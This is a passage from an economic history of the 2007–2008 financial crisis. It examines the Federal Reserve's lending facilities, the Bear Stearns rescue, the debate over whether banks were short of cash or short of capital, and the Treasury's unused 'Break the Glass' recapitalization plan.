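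Taylor and Williams also repeated their rivals' test with the previous day's spread added to the regression. The coefficient on that spread was 1.00, so this is effectively a test of daily changes in the spread. The results, in basis points with standard errors in brackets, show how much of the dispute remains.

| Who ran the test | What it explains | Effect of the TAF |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Williams | Level of the LIBOR spread | −9 (27) over five days |
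| McAndrews and colleagues, 2008 | Daily change in the LIBOR spread | −6.2 (1.3) per announcement |
| Taylor and Williams, repeating that test | LIBOR spread, given the day before | −5 (2) per announcement |
| The same | Certificate of deposit spread, given the day before | +2 (4) per announcement |

Both sides agree that LIBOR fell by 5 or 6 basis points when central banks announced more TAF lending, but they disagree about whether banks' actual borrowing costs fell. LIBOR came from a survey, and some banks may have understated their costs. On 7 April, banks paid more to borrow with collateral at the auction than the LIBOR banks reported paying to borrow without it, which is odd. McAndrews and colleagues reasonably reply that steady understatement affects the level of LIBOR much more than its daily changes, but this does not explain why rates on certificates of deposit did not move.

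McAndrews and colleagues have the stronger argument on method, which is to measure changes in the spread, and the TAF probably did lower the spread somewhat. But that doesn't show that the banks were sound. McAndrews and colleagues found that fear of default also raised the spread, and they say the TAF could not be expected to change the value of banks' mortgages. The cost of insuring the banks' debt reached a low on 12 October 2007 and then climbed for five months. In the first half of January 2008 it rose while the LIBOR–OIS spread fell sharply, so cash was getting cheaper even as lenders grew more worried about losses. In mid-February the Federal Reserve governor Frederic Mishkin cited the fall in the spread as a sign that the TAF might have helped. He was probably right about the TAF, but anyone who took the fall as a sign that the banks were healthier would have been wrong.

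### Panic or insolvency

Taylor, who had served in the Treasury under President Bush, concluded that officials had misdiagnosed the crisis by treating doubts about the banks as a shortage of cash. Anna Schwartz, who wrote the standard monetary history of the United States with Milton Friedman, made a similar criticism in the autumn of 2008. In the 1930s the Federal Reserve had let banks fail for lack of cash. She thought it was now responding as if the problem were the same, when the real problem was that lenders could not tell which firms were solvent.

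The Yale economist Gary Gorton gave the leading reply. He described the crisis as a run like those of the nineteenth century, except that the lenders who ran were firms in the repo market. They could not tell which securities contained bad mortgages, so they raised haircuts even on securities unrelated to housing, which forced sales that pushed prices below what the securities would eventually pay. Bernanke took the same side in a 2018 study, which found that signs of panic in funding markets predicted how far the economy then fell better than signs of damage to the finances of banks and households did. This is evidence about why the recession was deep, but it does not show that the banks would have been solvent without the panic. Bernanke was also judging a crisis he had managed.

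Accounting makes the two readings hard to separate. Suppose two banks each have debts of 95 and assets of 100, including 20 in the same mortgage bonds. The bonds will eventually pay 97 percent of what they promise, a loss of 0.6 for each bank. One bank runs short of cash and sells its bonds at 75 percent. The other sells nothing but must value its bonds at that price, so it records a loss of 5 and has no capital left. Its lenders see this and withdraw their money, which forces it to sell too. On the panic reading, the second bank was sound until the first one sold, but on the insolvency reading it would have failed sooner or later, because it had only 5 of capital against 95 of debt and held bonds that nobody could value.

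For some securities we can guess which reading fits better. Ashcraft and Schuermann projected that losses on their New Century pool would wipe out the lower layers of bonds but not reach the AAA layer. A panic could explain a steep fall in the price of the AAA bonds, but not the losses on the lower layers or on the CDOs built out of them. Several large banks held a lot of those CDOs.

Officials in early 2008 could not have settled whether the banks were short of cash or short of capital, and perhaps did not need to. New capital, unlike a loan, helps in both cases. With 10 of capital, the bank in the example above would have survived the fall in prices, and its lenders would have had less reason to leave. If the panic reading had turned out to be right, the cost of the extra capital would have fallen mainly on existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks when a bank sells new shares cheaply.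 That cost is mostly a transfer to the new shareholders, not a loss to the country.

### New capital and continuing dividends

The banks did raise capital quickly. In November 2007 Citigroup sold an investment fund owned by Abu Dhabi $7.5 billion of securities that would convert into shares. In December Morgan Stanley raised $5 billion from a Chinese state fund, and Merrill Lynch and UBS raised capital from investors in Singapore. Officials could reasonably take this as a sign that well-informed investors had confidence in the banks.

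Meanwhile the banks kept paying dividends. Citigroup was paying 54 cents a share each quarter on about 5 billion shares, or $2.7 billion, so the money from Abu Dhabi would have covered less than three quarterly payments. In January 2008 it cut the dividend to 32 cents, which still cost about $1.6 billion a quarter. Viral Acharya and his co-authors later found that large banks went on paying large dividends between 2007 and 2009 although heavy losses were widely expected. They also found that much of the new capital the banks raised was preferred stock and similar claims that behave more like debt, while common equity, which absorbs losses first, shrank.

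Bank managers had understandable reasons to keep paying dividends. A bank that cuts its dividend alone signals that it is in trouble, much as a bank that borrowed alone from the discount window did. The closer a bank is to insolvency, the more its owners also gain from a dividend at its creditors' expense. Suppose a bank has 5 of capital and faces losses of 7. If it pays no dividend, the owners lose everything and the creditors lose 2. If it pays out 1 first, the owners keep that 1 and the creditors lose 3.

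In the spring of 2009 supervisors finally tested the large banks together. They estimated what each of the 19 largest would lose in a deeper recession and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total, most of it common equity, even though the Treasury had already put large sums into the same banks. The economy had worsened a great deal since early 2008, so this figure is a poor measure of how much capital the banks lacked then. But the test shows that supervisors could estimate each bank's capital shortage within a few months of deciding to.

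### What supervisors could have required

The Federal Reserve was already judging banks' solvency to run the TAF. It lent only to banks in sound condition, which it identified from confidential ratings that supervisors give on a scale of 1 to 5. According to Armantier, Krieger and McAndrews, banks rated 3 or better could borrow at the Federal Reserve's ordinary terms, although a 3 signals moderate concern. Supervisors followed the largest banks continuously, but a small bank's rating might be eighteen months old. The ratings described the condition in which examiners had found each bank and did not estimate what it would lose if house prices fell by another fifth.

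Supervisors could have asked that question in the autumn of 2007 under their existing powers. They routinely examined the large banks' books, and the 2009 tests relied on the same authority. They could also have limited dividends, because a national bank already needed approval to pay out more than its recent retained profits, and the Federal Reserve could object to unsafe payments by the banks' parent companies. They did not have these powers over Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers, whose parent companies answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they could not buy bank shares with public money.

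The lack of public money is the best argument against an early test. In 2009 the Treasury could supply capital to any bank that failed to raise it, so the results were reassuring even about the weak ones. If supervisors had announced in January 2008 that ten large banks were short of capital, without public money to cover the shortfall, they might have started the run they feared. Keeping the results private would have reduced the danger, though leaks were likely, as Northern Rock had found.

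This objection has much less force against a halt to dividends at every large bank at once. A halt would not have required published results or a vote in Congress. Because it applied to every large bank, investors would have learned little from it about any one of them, much as simultaneous bidding removed the stigma from the auctions. Shareholders would have complained, and bank shares would probably have fallen, making it harder to sell new ones. The money saved would not have covered the losses that followed, but it would have been common equity, the kind of capital the banks were finding hardest to raise.

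## The Bear Stearns rescue and the calm that followed it

Bear Stearns was the fifth-largest investment bank in the United States. It took no insured deposits, so it could not normally borrow from the Federal Reserve, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised it. On Tuesday 11 March 2008 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said he was comfortable with the capital that Bear Stearns and its rivals held, according to the UMKC university news item *For Regulators Who Failed to Prevent Financial Meltdown*. On Thursday evening the SEC told the Federal Reserve and the Treasury that Bear Stearns expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning.

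### How Bear Stearns ran out of cash

Bear Stearns had been losing its lenders' confidence for months. In the summer of 2007 it repaid the repo lenders of one of its two failed hedge funds, which left it holding nearly $1.6 billion of subprime assets. In November it wrote down its mortgage holdings by $1.9 billion, according to the inquiry commission's account, as quoted by Crane Data. Over the autumn its own repo lenders, mostly money market funds, asked for more collateral and higher interest.

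The SEC required the parent company to keep a pool of cash and easily sold securities for emergencies. *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee in Support of New Guidance* (Cox, 2008) gives the size of the pool day by day.

| Date | Liquidity pool |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2008 | $8.4 billion |
| 6 March | $21.0 billion |
| Monday 10 March | $18.1 billion |
| Tuesday 11 March | $11.5 billion |
| Wednesday 12 March | $12.4 billion |
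| Thursday 13 March | $2.0 billion |

Rumours that the firm was short of cash began to spread late on the Monday. Cox also gives figures adjusted for the rule that protects customers' money, and these show the pool rising slightly on Tuesday, from $15.1 billion to $15.8 billion, although the table makes Tuesday look like the start of the collapse. An SEC (2008) statement put the firm's liquid assets that day at more than $17 billion. SEC staff were checking the numbers daily and, as late as Wednesday, had no clear reason from them to expect a bankruptcy.

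The pool was small compared with what lenders could ask for. At the end of November 2007 Bear Stearns owed more than $130 billion on loans backed by collateral, according to Money and Banking's *Liquidity Runs*. If lenders holding 14 percent of that had refused to renew, repaying them would have used up the pool's entire $18 billion. A repo lender who leaves returns the securities, which the firm can then sell, but cash from a sale took three business days to arrive. Securities sold on Thursday would have brought in money the following Tuesday, and the lenders wanted theirs on Friday. Customers were also closing their accounts, and Bear Stearns might have had to wait up to two days for the cash it had set aside for them.

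That night the chief executive, Alan Schwartz, told his board that the firm would have $5 billion in the morning but be overdrawn by $3 billion at Citibank. The firm expected to pay out between $12 billion and $15 billion over two days and had $2.8 billion of unsecured credit lines. These figures come from the New Bagehot Project's *Ad-Hoc Emergency Liquidity*, a Yale case study. Schwartz said the problem was liquidity, not solvency, and that one or two billion dollars of new capital would not stop the withdrawals.

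### The risk the supervisors left out

The SEC expected each investment bank to be able to survive a year without new unsecured loans. The firms' models assumed that they could still borrow against good collateral in any market, though perhaps on worse terms. On 13 and 14 March 2008, Bear Stearns found that it could not. SEC chairman Christopher Cox called this unprecedented in testimony that April. Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division, later said that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalized securities firm with good assets (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why*, 2009).

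The assumption had some basis, since collateral does make a loan safer. But if the borrower fails, the lender has to sell the collateral, probably while other lenders are selling theirs. If a money market fund lends $1 billion overnight against securities worth $1.05 billion, and their price falls by 7 percent before the fund can sell them after a default, it loses about $23.5 million. If Bear Stearns pays a quarter of a percentage point more than a safer borrower, the fund earns about $7,000 extra for the night. With those numbers, a one in 3,400 chance of bankruptcy before morning is enough to make the loan a bad deal.

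Cox concluded that the firm's fate was "the result of a lack of confidence, not a lack of capital". He relied on its Basel II capital ratio, which was about 13.5 percent at the end of February, well above the 10 percent that the Federal Reserve expected of a strong bank. But that ratio, like Northern Rock's, counted many assets at only part of their value. In November 2007 the firm's assets were nearly 38 times its equity, so a fall of 2.7 percent in their value would have wiped out the shareholders. Lenders who could not value the firm's mortgage securities had reason to look at its leverage.

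### Friday's loan and Sunday's sale

The Federal Reserve had no examiners inside Bear Stearns on Thursday, so the New York Fed sent a team overnight to look at the books. At 5 a.m. officials agreed on a loan under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed the Fed to lend to any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if the company could not get adequate credit from banks. The Fed had not lent under that section since the Great Depression. Inside the New York Fed, William Dudley and Meg McConnell, a close adviser to Timothy Geithner, opposed the loan.

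The New York Fed lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan Chase, the bank that handled Bear Stearns's repo trades, and JPMorgan passed the money on to Bear Stearns. The loan was secured by $13.8 billion of Bear Stearns's assets, a haircut of 6.5 percent. It was non-recourse, so if Bear Stearns failed, the New York Fed could keep the collateral but could not ask JPMorgan to cover a loss.

Officials expected Friday morning's announcement to calm the markets, but Bear Stearns's shares rose by about a tenth and then fell by nearly 40 percent within the first half hour of trading. Bear Stearns and JPMorgan had said that the loan could last 28 days, but nobody had published its size, the loan documents did not exist, and JPMorgan was slow to hand over the money. State Street, a Boston bank, refused to lend to Bear Stearns overnight even after Geithner phoned to remind its managers that the Federal Reserve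 stood behind the firm. Savers had behaved in much the same way when the Bank of England announced its loan to Northern Rock. Both loans showed people that the firm had run out of money but gave them no protection if it failed.

By Friday evening Geithner and Henry Paulson had told Schwartz to find a buyer before Monday. In his Senate testimony, *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures*, Geithner (2008) says that only JPMorgan would consider a binding offer that also covered Bear Stearns's short-term debts. On Sunday morning JPMorgan's executives told Geithner that they were now much more worried about the risks Bear Stearns had taken. The New York Fed could not buy shares in either firm and was not willing to guarantee Bear Stearns's debts, but it could lend against collateral.

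On Sunday 16 March, JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns for $2 a share, a price it later raised to $10. The shares had peaked at $168 a year earlier. The Federal Reserve promised up to $30 billion of financing. Under the final terms, $30 billion of Bear Stearns's riskier assets went into a new company called Maiden Lane. The New York Fed lent the company $28.8 billion, and JPMorgan lent it $1.2 billion and agreed to bear the first losses. If the assets lost 10 percent of their value, JPMorgan would lose its entire loan and the New York Fed would lose $1.8 billion.

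### What the rescue showed about firms outside deposit insurance

Geithner told the senators that if Bear Stearns had suddenly gone bankrupt, companies that had used derivatives with it to protect themselves would have rushed to replace that protection, and its lenders would have sold their collateral into falling markets. People would also have begun to doubt similar firms. He later wrote that he expected Lehman Brothers to be next and Merrill Lynch after that.

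No one can observe what a bankruptcy on 14 March would have done, and Geithner was defending his own decision. But there is some independent evidence of contagion. A daily New York Fed monitoring note on Lehman (2008) shows that Lehman's shares hit a twelve-month low of $20.25 on 17 March, the first trading day after the sale. The shares fell that low even though the government had helped arrange a rescue and opened a new source of loans to Lehman itself.

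The weekend also exposed a gap in the law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take over a failed commercial bank, pay insured depositors and sell the business, but no agency had that power over the parent company of a securities firm. On Thursday evening the SEC and Bear Stearns discussed which kind of bankruptcy petition to file. The only alternative was to find a buyer in three days, which gave JPMorgan the stronger bargaining position. Its late doubts led the Federal Reserve to make a loan it had not planned. Six months later Bernanke told the FOMC that the ideal remedy for moral hazard was "to have in place before the crisis begins a well-developed structure" for such cases, according to a brief on the 2008 transcripts by the Levy Institute, an American research institute.

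### Lending to securities dealers

The Federal Reserve had begun to extend its lending to securities firms before it knew that Bear Stearns was failing. On 11 March it announced the Term Securities Lending Facility (TSLF), which would let primary dealers, the firms that trade directly with the New York Fed, borrow Treasury securities against mortgage securities and other collateral. This would give dealers collateral that repo lenders still accepted in place of collateral they distrusted. On the FOMC's call on 10 March, Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed was uneasy about the facility and said he could see the criticism of "almost lending blind". On 12 March a lawyer for Bear Stearns asked whether the New York Fed could bring the launch forward, but the facility was not ready.

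The second scheme, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility (PDCF), offered dealers overnight cash. The Board approved it on Sunday 16 March, and it opened on Monday. Officials designed it in a weekend, under a law dating from the 1930s. They could in principle have designed it the previous autumn, when Bear Stearns's lenders were already asking for more collateral. The law allowed such lending only in unusual and exigent circumstances, and dealers could still borrow in the market until March, but the Federal Reserve could have prepared the rules and tested the systems without lending any money. If Bear Stearns had been able to use the PDCF on 10 March, it would probably not have run out of cash that week, though it might still have failed later.

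### The calm from April to June

On 18 March the Federal Reserve cut its main rate by three-quarters of a point, to 2.25 percent. It cut once more, to 2 percent, at the end of April and then stopped. Share prices recovered into May and the cost of insuring banks' debt fell. David Wong, the treasurer of Morgan Stanley, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in hindsight the markets were "surprisingly stable" until September.

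In June 2008, Dudley told the FOMC that markets had become "more resilient to bad news", according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on June 24–25, 2008* (2008). The LIBOR–OIS spread had narrowed since the Federal Reserve enlarged the TAF auctions in May, and dealers had little demand for the TSLF, with only one of its last nine auctions attracting enough bids. He also said that much of the news was bad. Lehman had reported a considerably larger second-quarter loss than expected, and financial companies' share prices had fallen below their March low.

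Few healthy dealers were relying on the PDCF. On 12 June the firms using it owed $8.7 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Primary Dealer Credit Facility Collateral Report* (2008). Bear Stearns owed $7.4 billion of this, and Countrywide, which Bank of America was about to buy, owed $1.2 billion. Dudley expected little borrowing once the two takeovers closed. Other dealers had borrowed at times, and some had announced that they were only testing the facility. Dudley took these announcements as a sign of some stigma.

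### Inflation returns to the centre of the debate

By August, consumer prices were close to 5 percent higher than a year earlier, mostly because of energy and food. The question at that month's Federal Reserve meeting was when to raise interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 5, 2008* (2008), Fisher thought inflation expectations were "becoming unmoored". He said that a Wal-Mart supplier had demanded a 9 percent price increase and that a snack company was planning its second large increase of the year. Bernanke asked him why the official figures showed so little of this outside energy and commodities.

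Jeffrey Lacker of the Richmond Fed pointed out that the main interest rate, after subtracting expected inflation, was lower than at any time since the 1970s. He feared that while the committee waited for certainty, the public would come to expect higher prices, as it had in that decade. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed similarly argued that the lending facilities should deal with any remaining trouble in the markets, so that the committee could use the interest rate against inflation. The Federal Reserve had tried to keep these two jobs separate since August 2007.

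Janet Yellen of San Francisco answered that she saw "not the slightest inkling" of pressure on wages, without which inflation is hard to sustain. Oil prices had also started to fall. She and Frederic Mishkin had the stronger argument, because a one-time jump in energy and food had caused most of the rise in prices. Still, the worry about inflation was reasonable given what was known in early August. The committee left its rate at 2 percent instead of raising it.

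The concern about inflation did more harm by limiting what officials thought they could do in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's staff had prepared a scenario of severe financial stress in which the economy held up fairly well, largely because the committee cut its rate below 1 percent. Randall Kroszner, a governor, told his colleagues that he did not think they could possibly cut that far in the current environment. If he was right, the staff's scenario was too optimistic.

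### Bullard's argument and the evidence against it

James Bullard, who had succeeded William Poole as president of the St. Louis Fed and had no vote that year, gave the most optimistic assessment at the August meeting. He said that systemic risk, the risk that one firm's failure would bring down others, had "dropped dramatically and possibly to zero". He argued that a failure can ruin sound firms only if it surprises them, and that after a year of crisis every large firm knew others might fail and had protected itself out of self-interest. He concluded that a bankruptcy would now cause losses but not a collapse. Bullard added that Congress had dealt with the remaining danger, from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by passing a housing law in July.

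Plosser agreed that the committee should begin to play down systemic risk. Lacker also commended Bullard's discussion, but he argued that systemic risk was a "notoriously slippery" idea that people invoked without a theory. The Levy Institute's brief describes both men as strongly agreeing with Bullard, which is accurate for Plosser but slightly overstates Lacker's agreement.

The weakness in Bullard's argument is that lenders protect themselves mainly by making it easier to withdraw their money, as buyers of commercial paper did in August 2007 by lending for shorter periods. Elizabeth Duke, who joined the Board that morning, reported that several bankers had orders to cut the overnight credit they offered other banks, sometimes by half, regardless of the bank. When all lenders have prepared this way, the next firm they doubt can lose its funding faster than Bear Stearns did.

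Mishkin disagreed with Bullard. He said that the worst of the Great Depression came about a year after the first shock, and that banks had entered the current crisis with strong balance sheets but no longer had them. If another large firm failed now, he said, "really bad things could happen".

The news of the previous six weeks supported Mishkin. In July regulators closed IndyMac, a California mortgage bank, and depositors with more than the insured amount took losses. Kroszner called it the second-largest bank failure in American history by dollar size. Yellen expected more failures in her region. The shares of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fell sharply the same month, and some foreign central banks stopped adding to their holdings of the two companies' debt. By August Freddie Mac's shares were worth about $5 billion, while it owned or guaranteed about $2.2 trillion of mortgages. Dudley said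 the housing law had averted a meltdown for the time being but was not a cure.

Kroszner told the committee that studies by the Board and the New York Fed, using different methods, had each estimated total losses of about $900 billion. That is nine times the highest figure Bernanke had mentioned to senators in July 2007. American and European institutions had written down about $400 billion so far. Not all of the remaining $500 billion would fall on them, but Kroszner thought that if the banks had to value their assets at current prices, their capital ratios would be "much, much thinner" than they reported. Eric Rosengren of Boston called the failure of one or more relatively large institutions "a real possibility". Kevin Warsh, another governor, said he did not know whether hidden losses were so large and widespread that many more firms than expected might not survive.

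Some officials had therefore recognized the solvency problem by early August. They disagreed with colleagues about how serious it was, and the meeting's main decision, on the interest rate, could do little to solve it. The Board and the Reserve Banks had no public money to put into banks and would have had to ask Congress for it.

### Two readings of the calm

One explanation for the calm after March is that the Federal Reserve's lending facilities worked. Money and Banking's *Ten Years After Bear* (2018) takes roughly this view, saying that the Federal Reserve turned itself into a modern lender of last resort to deal with a pure liquidity crisis. The other explanation is that lenders had seen the government protect Bear Stearns's creditors and expected it to do the same for the next firm, so they stopped worrying about whom they were lending to.

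Dudley reported in his June briefing that the shares of the four remaining investment banks were depressed, while insurance against their default was much cheaper than in March. Both readings explain this, because shareholders lose first, and Bear Stearns's shareholders had lost almost everything. Dudley credited both the PDCF and the Federal Reserve's part in the Bear Stearns sale.

The price of the insurance helps a little in choosing between them. On 25 June, insuring Lehman's debt cost 2.62 percent a year. If creditors of a bankrupt Lehman could expect to recover 40 percent, that price implies roughly a 4.4 percent chance of default within a year. Lenders who were certain of a rescue would have paid far less. The firms did not act as if they were certain of one either. Lehman, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all sharply cut their ratio of assets to equity in the second quarter, after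 raising it in the first.

Lehman's short-term lenders told the New York Fed that the PDCF was a critical reason for keeping their credit lines open. This made sense even if they did not expect another rescue. A fund lending overnight to Lehman knew that if it asked for its money back, Lehman could take the same securities to the Federal Reserve the next day and borrow enough to repay it. The fund could therefore keep lending without judging whether Lehman was solvent. This favours the first reading, at least for the short-term lenders, but it also means that their willingness to lend was poor evidence of Lehman's health. Because the Federal Reserve had deliberately steadied funding markets, those markets had become a less reliable guide to trouble at the dealers.

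The protection covered only securities that the PDCF accepted. It gave no assurance to long-term creditors and trading partners, who were free to leave.

### What firms did with the six months

The ten largest American banks and the four investment banks had raised billions of dollars in new equity by the summer. Warsh divided these efforts into rounds. In the "vanity round" of November and December 2007, foreign state funds invested after very little checking. In the "confessional round" that ran into the spring, firms admitted to losses and asked for more capital. The round under way in August was the hardest, because investors had already heard several such admissions.

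Merrill Lynch's case shows how much more expensive waiting had become. That summer it sold mortgage-related CDOs with a face value of $30.6 billion to Lone Star, an investment firm, for $6.7 billion, or 22 cents on the dollar. A few weeks earlier it had carried them on its books at $11.1 billion. It also lent Lone Star 75 percent of the purchase price on non-recourse terms, so Merrill Lynch would bear most of any further loss on the CDOs. The sale reduced its exposure by only $1.7 billion. To raise new equity, it reportedly diluted existing shareholders by 38 percent. It also had to pay $2.5 billion to Temasek, a Singapore state fund, because it had promised to compensate Temasek if later investors bought shares at a lower price.

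Any firm valuing similar CDOs at 36 cents, as Merrill Lynch had, now had to explain why they were worth more than 22 cents. Yet Duke said that banks with spare capital seemed to be using it for small share buybacks or dividend increases to show confidence.

Lehman cut its leverage and kept its lenders. The New York Fed's note of 25 June shows that supervisors were following Lehman's cash, share price and lenders' decisions daily. It records that Freddie Mac, which was itself about to lose its investors' confidence, had renewed a one-month loan of $1 billion to Lehman.

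### What supervisors did and left undone

Supervisors corrected the mistake that Bear Stearns had exposed. In June the New York Fed tested dealers' liquidity by assuming that a firm lost all its unsecured funding and part of its secured funding, according to the Federal Reserve's *Primary Dealer Monitoring* (2008). The test assumed that lenders would renew all repo backed by the safest securities, which the Federal Reserve accepts in its ordinary market operations, but would refuse to renew 20 percent of repo backed by other liquid bonds, 50 percent for less liquid bonds and 100 percent for illiquid ones. Hedge funds and other clients would also withdraw half of the cash they kept with the firm.

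Suppose a dealer has $200 billion of repo, with $100 billion against the safest securities, $50 billion against liquid bonds, $30 billion against less liquid ones and $20 billion against illiquid ones. It would have to find nothing for the safest securities, $10 billion for the liquid bonds, $15 billion for the less liquid ones and $20 billion for the illiquid ones, or $45 billion in total. Under the assumption behind Bear Stearns's pool, it would have had to find nothing at all for any of it. Assuming zero for the safest securities was still generous, because Bear Stearns had struggled to borrow even against high-quality collateral, but a dealer could now borrow against those securities from the PDCF.

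The SEC also said in May that it would make investment banks disclose their capital and liquidity (The Washington Times, 2008). Disclosure would have helped if the figures had been reassuring. The Federal Reserve discussed extending its lending schemes on a call on 24 July (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of the Federal Open Market Committee Conference Call*, 2008), and then added 84-day TAF loans.

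These steps all concerned cash. Supervisors did not require the investment banks to raise a set amount of capital in May, when share prices were higher and buyers easier to find. The Federal Reserve had no formal authority over the firms' capital, but it was now their lender of last resort and could have made raising capital a condition of access to the PDCF. Geithner had argued to Fisher in August 2007 that conditions weaken a promise of support. That objection was serious on the Monday after the rescue but much weaker two months later, when hardly anyone was borrowing.

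No one created a way to close a large securities firm either. Cox said in an SEC statement that it was up to Congress to decide whether investment banks should have permanent access to central bank loans. That spring, Treasury officials drew up a plan to buy bank assets, but nobody sent it to Congress.

According to the Levy Institute, a New York Fed supervisor told the FOMC in June, three months after the rescue, that the Federal Reserve still had no hard numbers on what the run on Bear Stearns had consisted of. Those numbers would have shown which lenders left first and what collateral they had been lending against, and therefore which of Lehman's lenders to watch.

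In August Dudley said that if dealers turned to the Federal Reserve at once for everything they borrowed through tri-party repo, it could not at the time take enough money back out of the banking system to keep the overnight rate at its target. Dealers borrowed trillions of dollars in this market, in which a clearing bank stands between lender and borrower. He thought the Federal Reserve could handle hundreds of billions, partly because the Treasury had agreed to sell special bills on its behalf, and he called it unlikely that dealers would need the full amount.

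The PDCF continued to accept a narrower range of collateral than the tri-party market did. On Sunday 14 September, the Board widened the range to everything that market accepted, according to a Federal Reserve (2008) record of its decisions. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the next day.

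## September 2008 and whether Congress would have acted sooner

Between 7 and 20 September 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, rescued AIG, guaranteed money market funds and asked Congress for $700 billion. Treasury officials had outlined the main options behind that request in the spring, but they have since argued that Congress would have refused it any earlier. If they are right, most of the decision lag was outside their control.

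### Two weeks in September

In July Congress had given the Treasury the power to put money into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Henry Paulson hoped that having the power would be enough to calm investors, but the companies' shares kept falling. Swagel (2009), who was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy at the time, writes in *The Financial Crisis* that Paulson told his staff on 28 July to find out whether the two companies were solvent. Some weeks later a team from Morgan Stanley reported that both looked deeply insolvent, which the companies' own examiners found hard to accept. On 7 September the government placed both in conservatorship, which means their regulator runs them, and promised each up to $100 billion of capital.

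Lehman's lenders and customers deserted it that week. The economist Laurence Ball (2016) writes in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that officials almost sold the firm to Barclays, a British bank, over the following weekend, but that British regulators insisted on a vote by Barclays' shareholders, which would have taken a month or two to organize. Lehman filed for bankruptcy at 1:45 on Monday morning. Swagel recalls that Monday felt like a good day at the Treasury because the government had left the outcome to the market.

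On Tuesday 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend to AIG, which had $1 trillion of assets. The same day the FOMC left its main interest rate at 2 percent and said in its statement that the risks to growth and to inflation were both "of significant concern". David Stockton, the Federal Reserve's chief forecaster, told the meeting he still expected a very gradual pickup in growth. Bernanke thought the country was probably in recession already, but said that the rate cuts of the spring were "looking pretty good", according to Treasury & Risk's *How Quantitative Easing Came to Be* (2014). The economy then shrank at an annual rate of 8.3 percent in the last quarter of the year. According to Slate's *New Documents Show How the Fed Blew It* (2014), the transcript shows that members knew the data favoured a cut but never seriously debated one. Crane Data quotes William Dudley warning them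 that investors now saw much more risk in the debt of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs than they had on Sunday.

Shares in the Reserve Fund, a money market fund that held Lehman's debt, fell below the $1 that such funds try to maintain. Investors withdrew about $200 billion net from money market funds between 5 and 19 September, more than 7 percent of the funds' assets, and the funds began to hoard cash. The rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper jumped from 2.4 percent on Friday 12 September to 5.7 percent the following Wednesday. Companies called the Treasury to say they might not be able to pay their staff.

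On the evening of 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders that the whole economy was in danger. The next day the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, drawing on its main emergency reserve. On 20 September it sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with a clause that barred any court or agency from reviewing its decisions. The Treasury said it was dissatisfied with rescuing firms one at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act and Recent Financial Turmoil*.

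### The claim that Congress would have refused

Swagel writes that legislation was possible only once Paulson and Bernanke could tell Congress that "the crisis was at the doorstep". He admits that by then it might be too late. Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that September 2008 was when "for the first time we believed that we could get Congress to act". These are recollections by people defending their own conduct, and Swagel concedes that readers will find his account self-serving. Their claims about how Congress would have voted earlier are also untested, because nobody called a vote.

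Swagel notes that Democrats had won control of both chambers in the 2006 election, and that their leaders and the Bush White House distrusted each other. He thinks House Republicans would have balked at letting the government buy a large part of the banking system, and that Democrats would not have voted for something so unpopular unless enough Republicans shared the blame.

### The plan the Treasury kept in reserve

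In February 2008 Paulson asked his staff to work out options with the Federal Reserve. After Bear Stearns collapsed, Swagel and Neel Kashkari, another of Paulson's advisers, set them out in a memo that went through more than a dozen drafts in March and April. In April Paulson took both men to Bernanke's office to present it, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. They called it "Break the Glass: Bank Recapitalization Plan", after the kind of fire alarm that sits behind a pane of glass. It offered four options:

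- buy mortgage-related assets from the banks
- leave the assets with the banks and insure them against loss
- buy shares in the banks
- refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee

The memo proposed a $500 billion fund. An outside estimate was that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. The fund had to be larger than the losses because buying assets adds capital only by the amount the government overpays. If the government spent $320 billion on assets that the banks carried at $300 billion, and $180 billion on bank shares, capital would rise by $20 billion from the assets and $180 billion from the shares. The banks would have to raise the remaining $50 billion themselves to cover the losses.

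According to Swagel, the problem was now inadequate capital rather than insufficient liquidity, so the Treasury should take over the lead from the Federal Reserve. The memo shows that Treasury staff had recognized a solvency problem by April 2008, so the five months to September were a decision lag.

In April, Swagel and his colleagues thought the request was hopeless. The economy was still growing, and the first tax rebates were just starting to go out. They could not imagine Congress granting such a fund, let alone leaving it unspent. Jester and colleagues add that officials feared a refusal might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent.

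Invented numbers can illustrate when that fear would justify not asking Congress. Suppose a fund granted in April would have saved the country $300 billion, and a refusal had a one-in-five chance of starting a panic that cost $500 billion. Asking would be worthwhile if Congress was more than 25 percent likely to agree. If the chance of panic was three in five, Congress would have to be more than 50 percent likely to agree. Both thresholds fall if the panic was likely to come anyway, since a refusal would then only bring it forward. Officials could also have sounded out a few congressional leaders in private, as Paulson and Bernanke did on 18 September. In his account of the plan, Swagel describes discussions with the Federal Reserve but none with members of Congress.

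Swagel also reports that Treasury officials thought the danger was passing. They thought the Federal Reserve's new loans to securities dealers had removed the risk of another sudden collapse, and they expected housing to stop holding back growth by the end of 2008. In February, Treasury economists had forecast unemployment of 5.5 to 6 percent by December, or 6.5 percent or more if markets did worse than expected. It reached 7.2 percent. An official who believed the forecast would have had a weak case for asking Congress to act, and less reason to risk asking.

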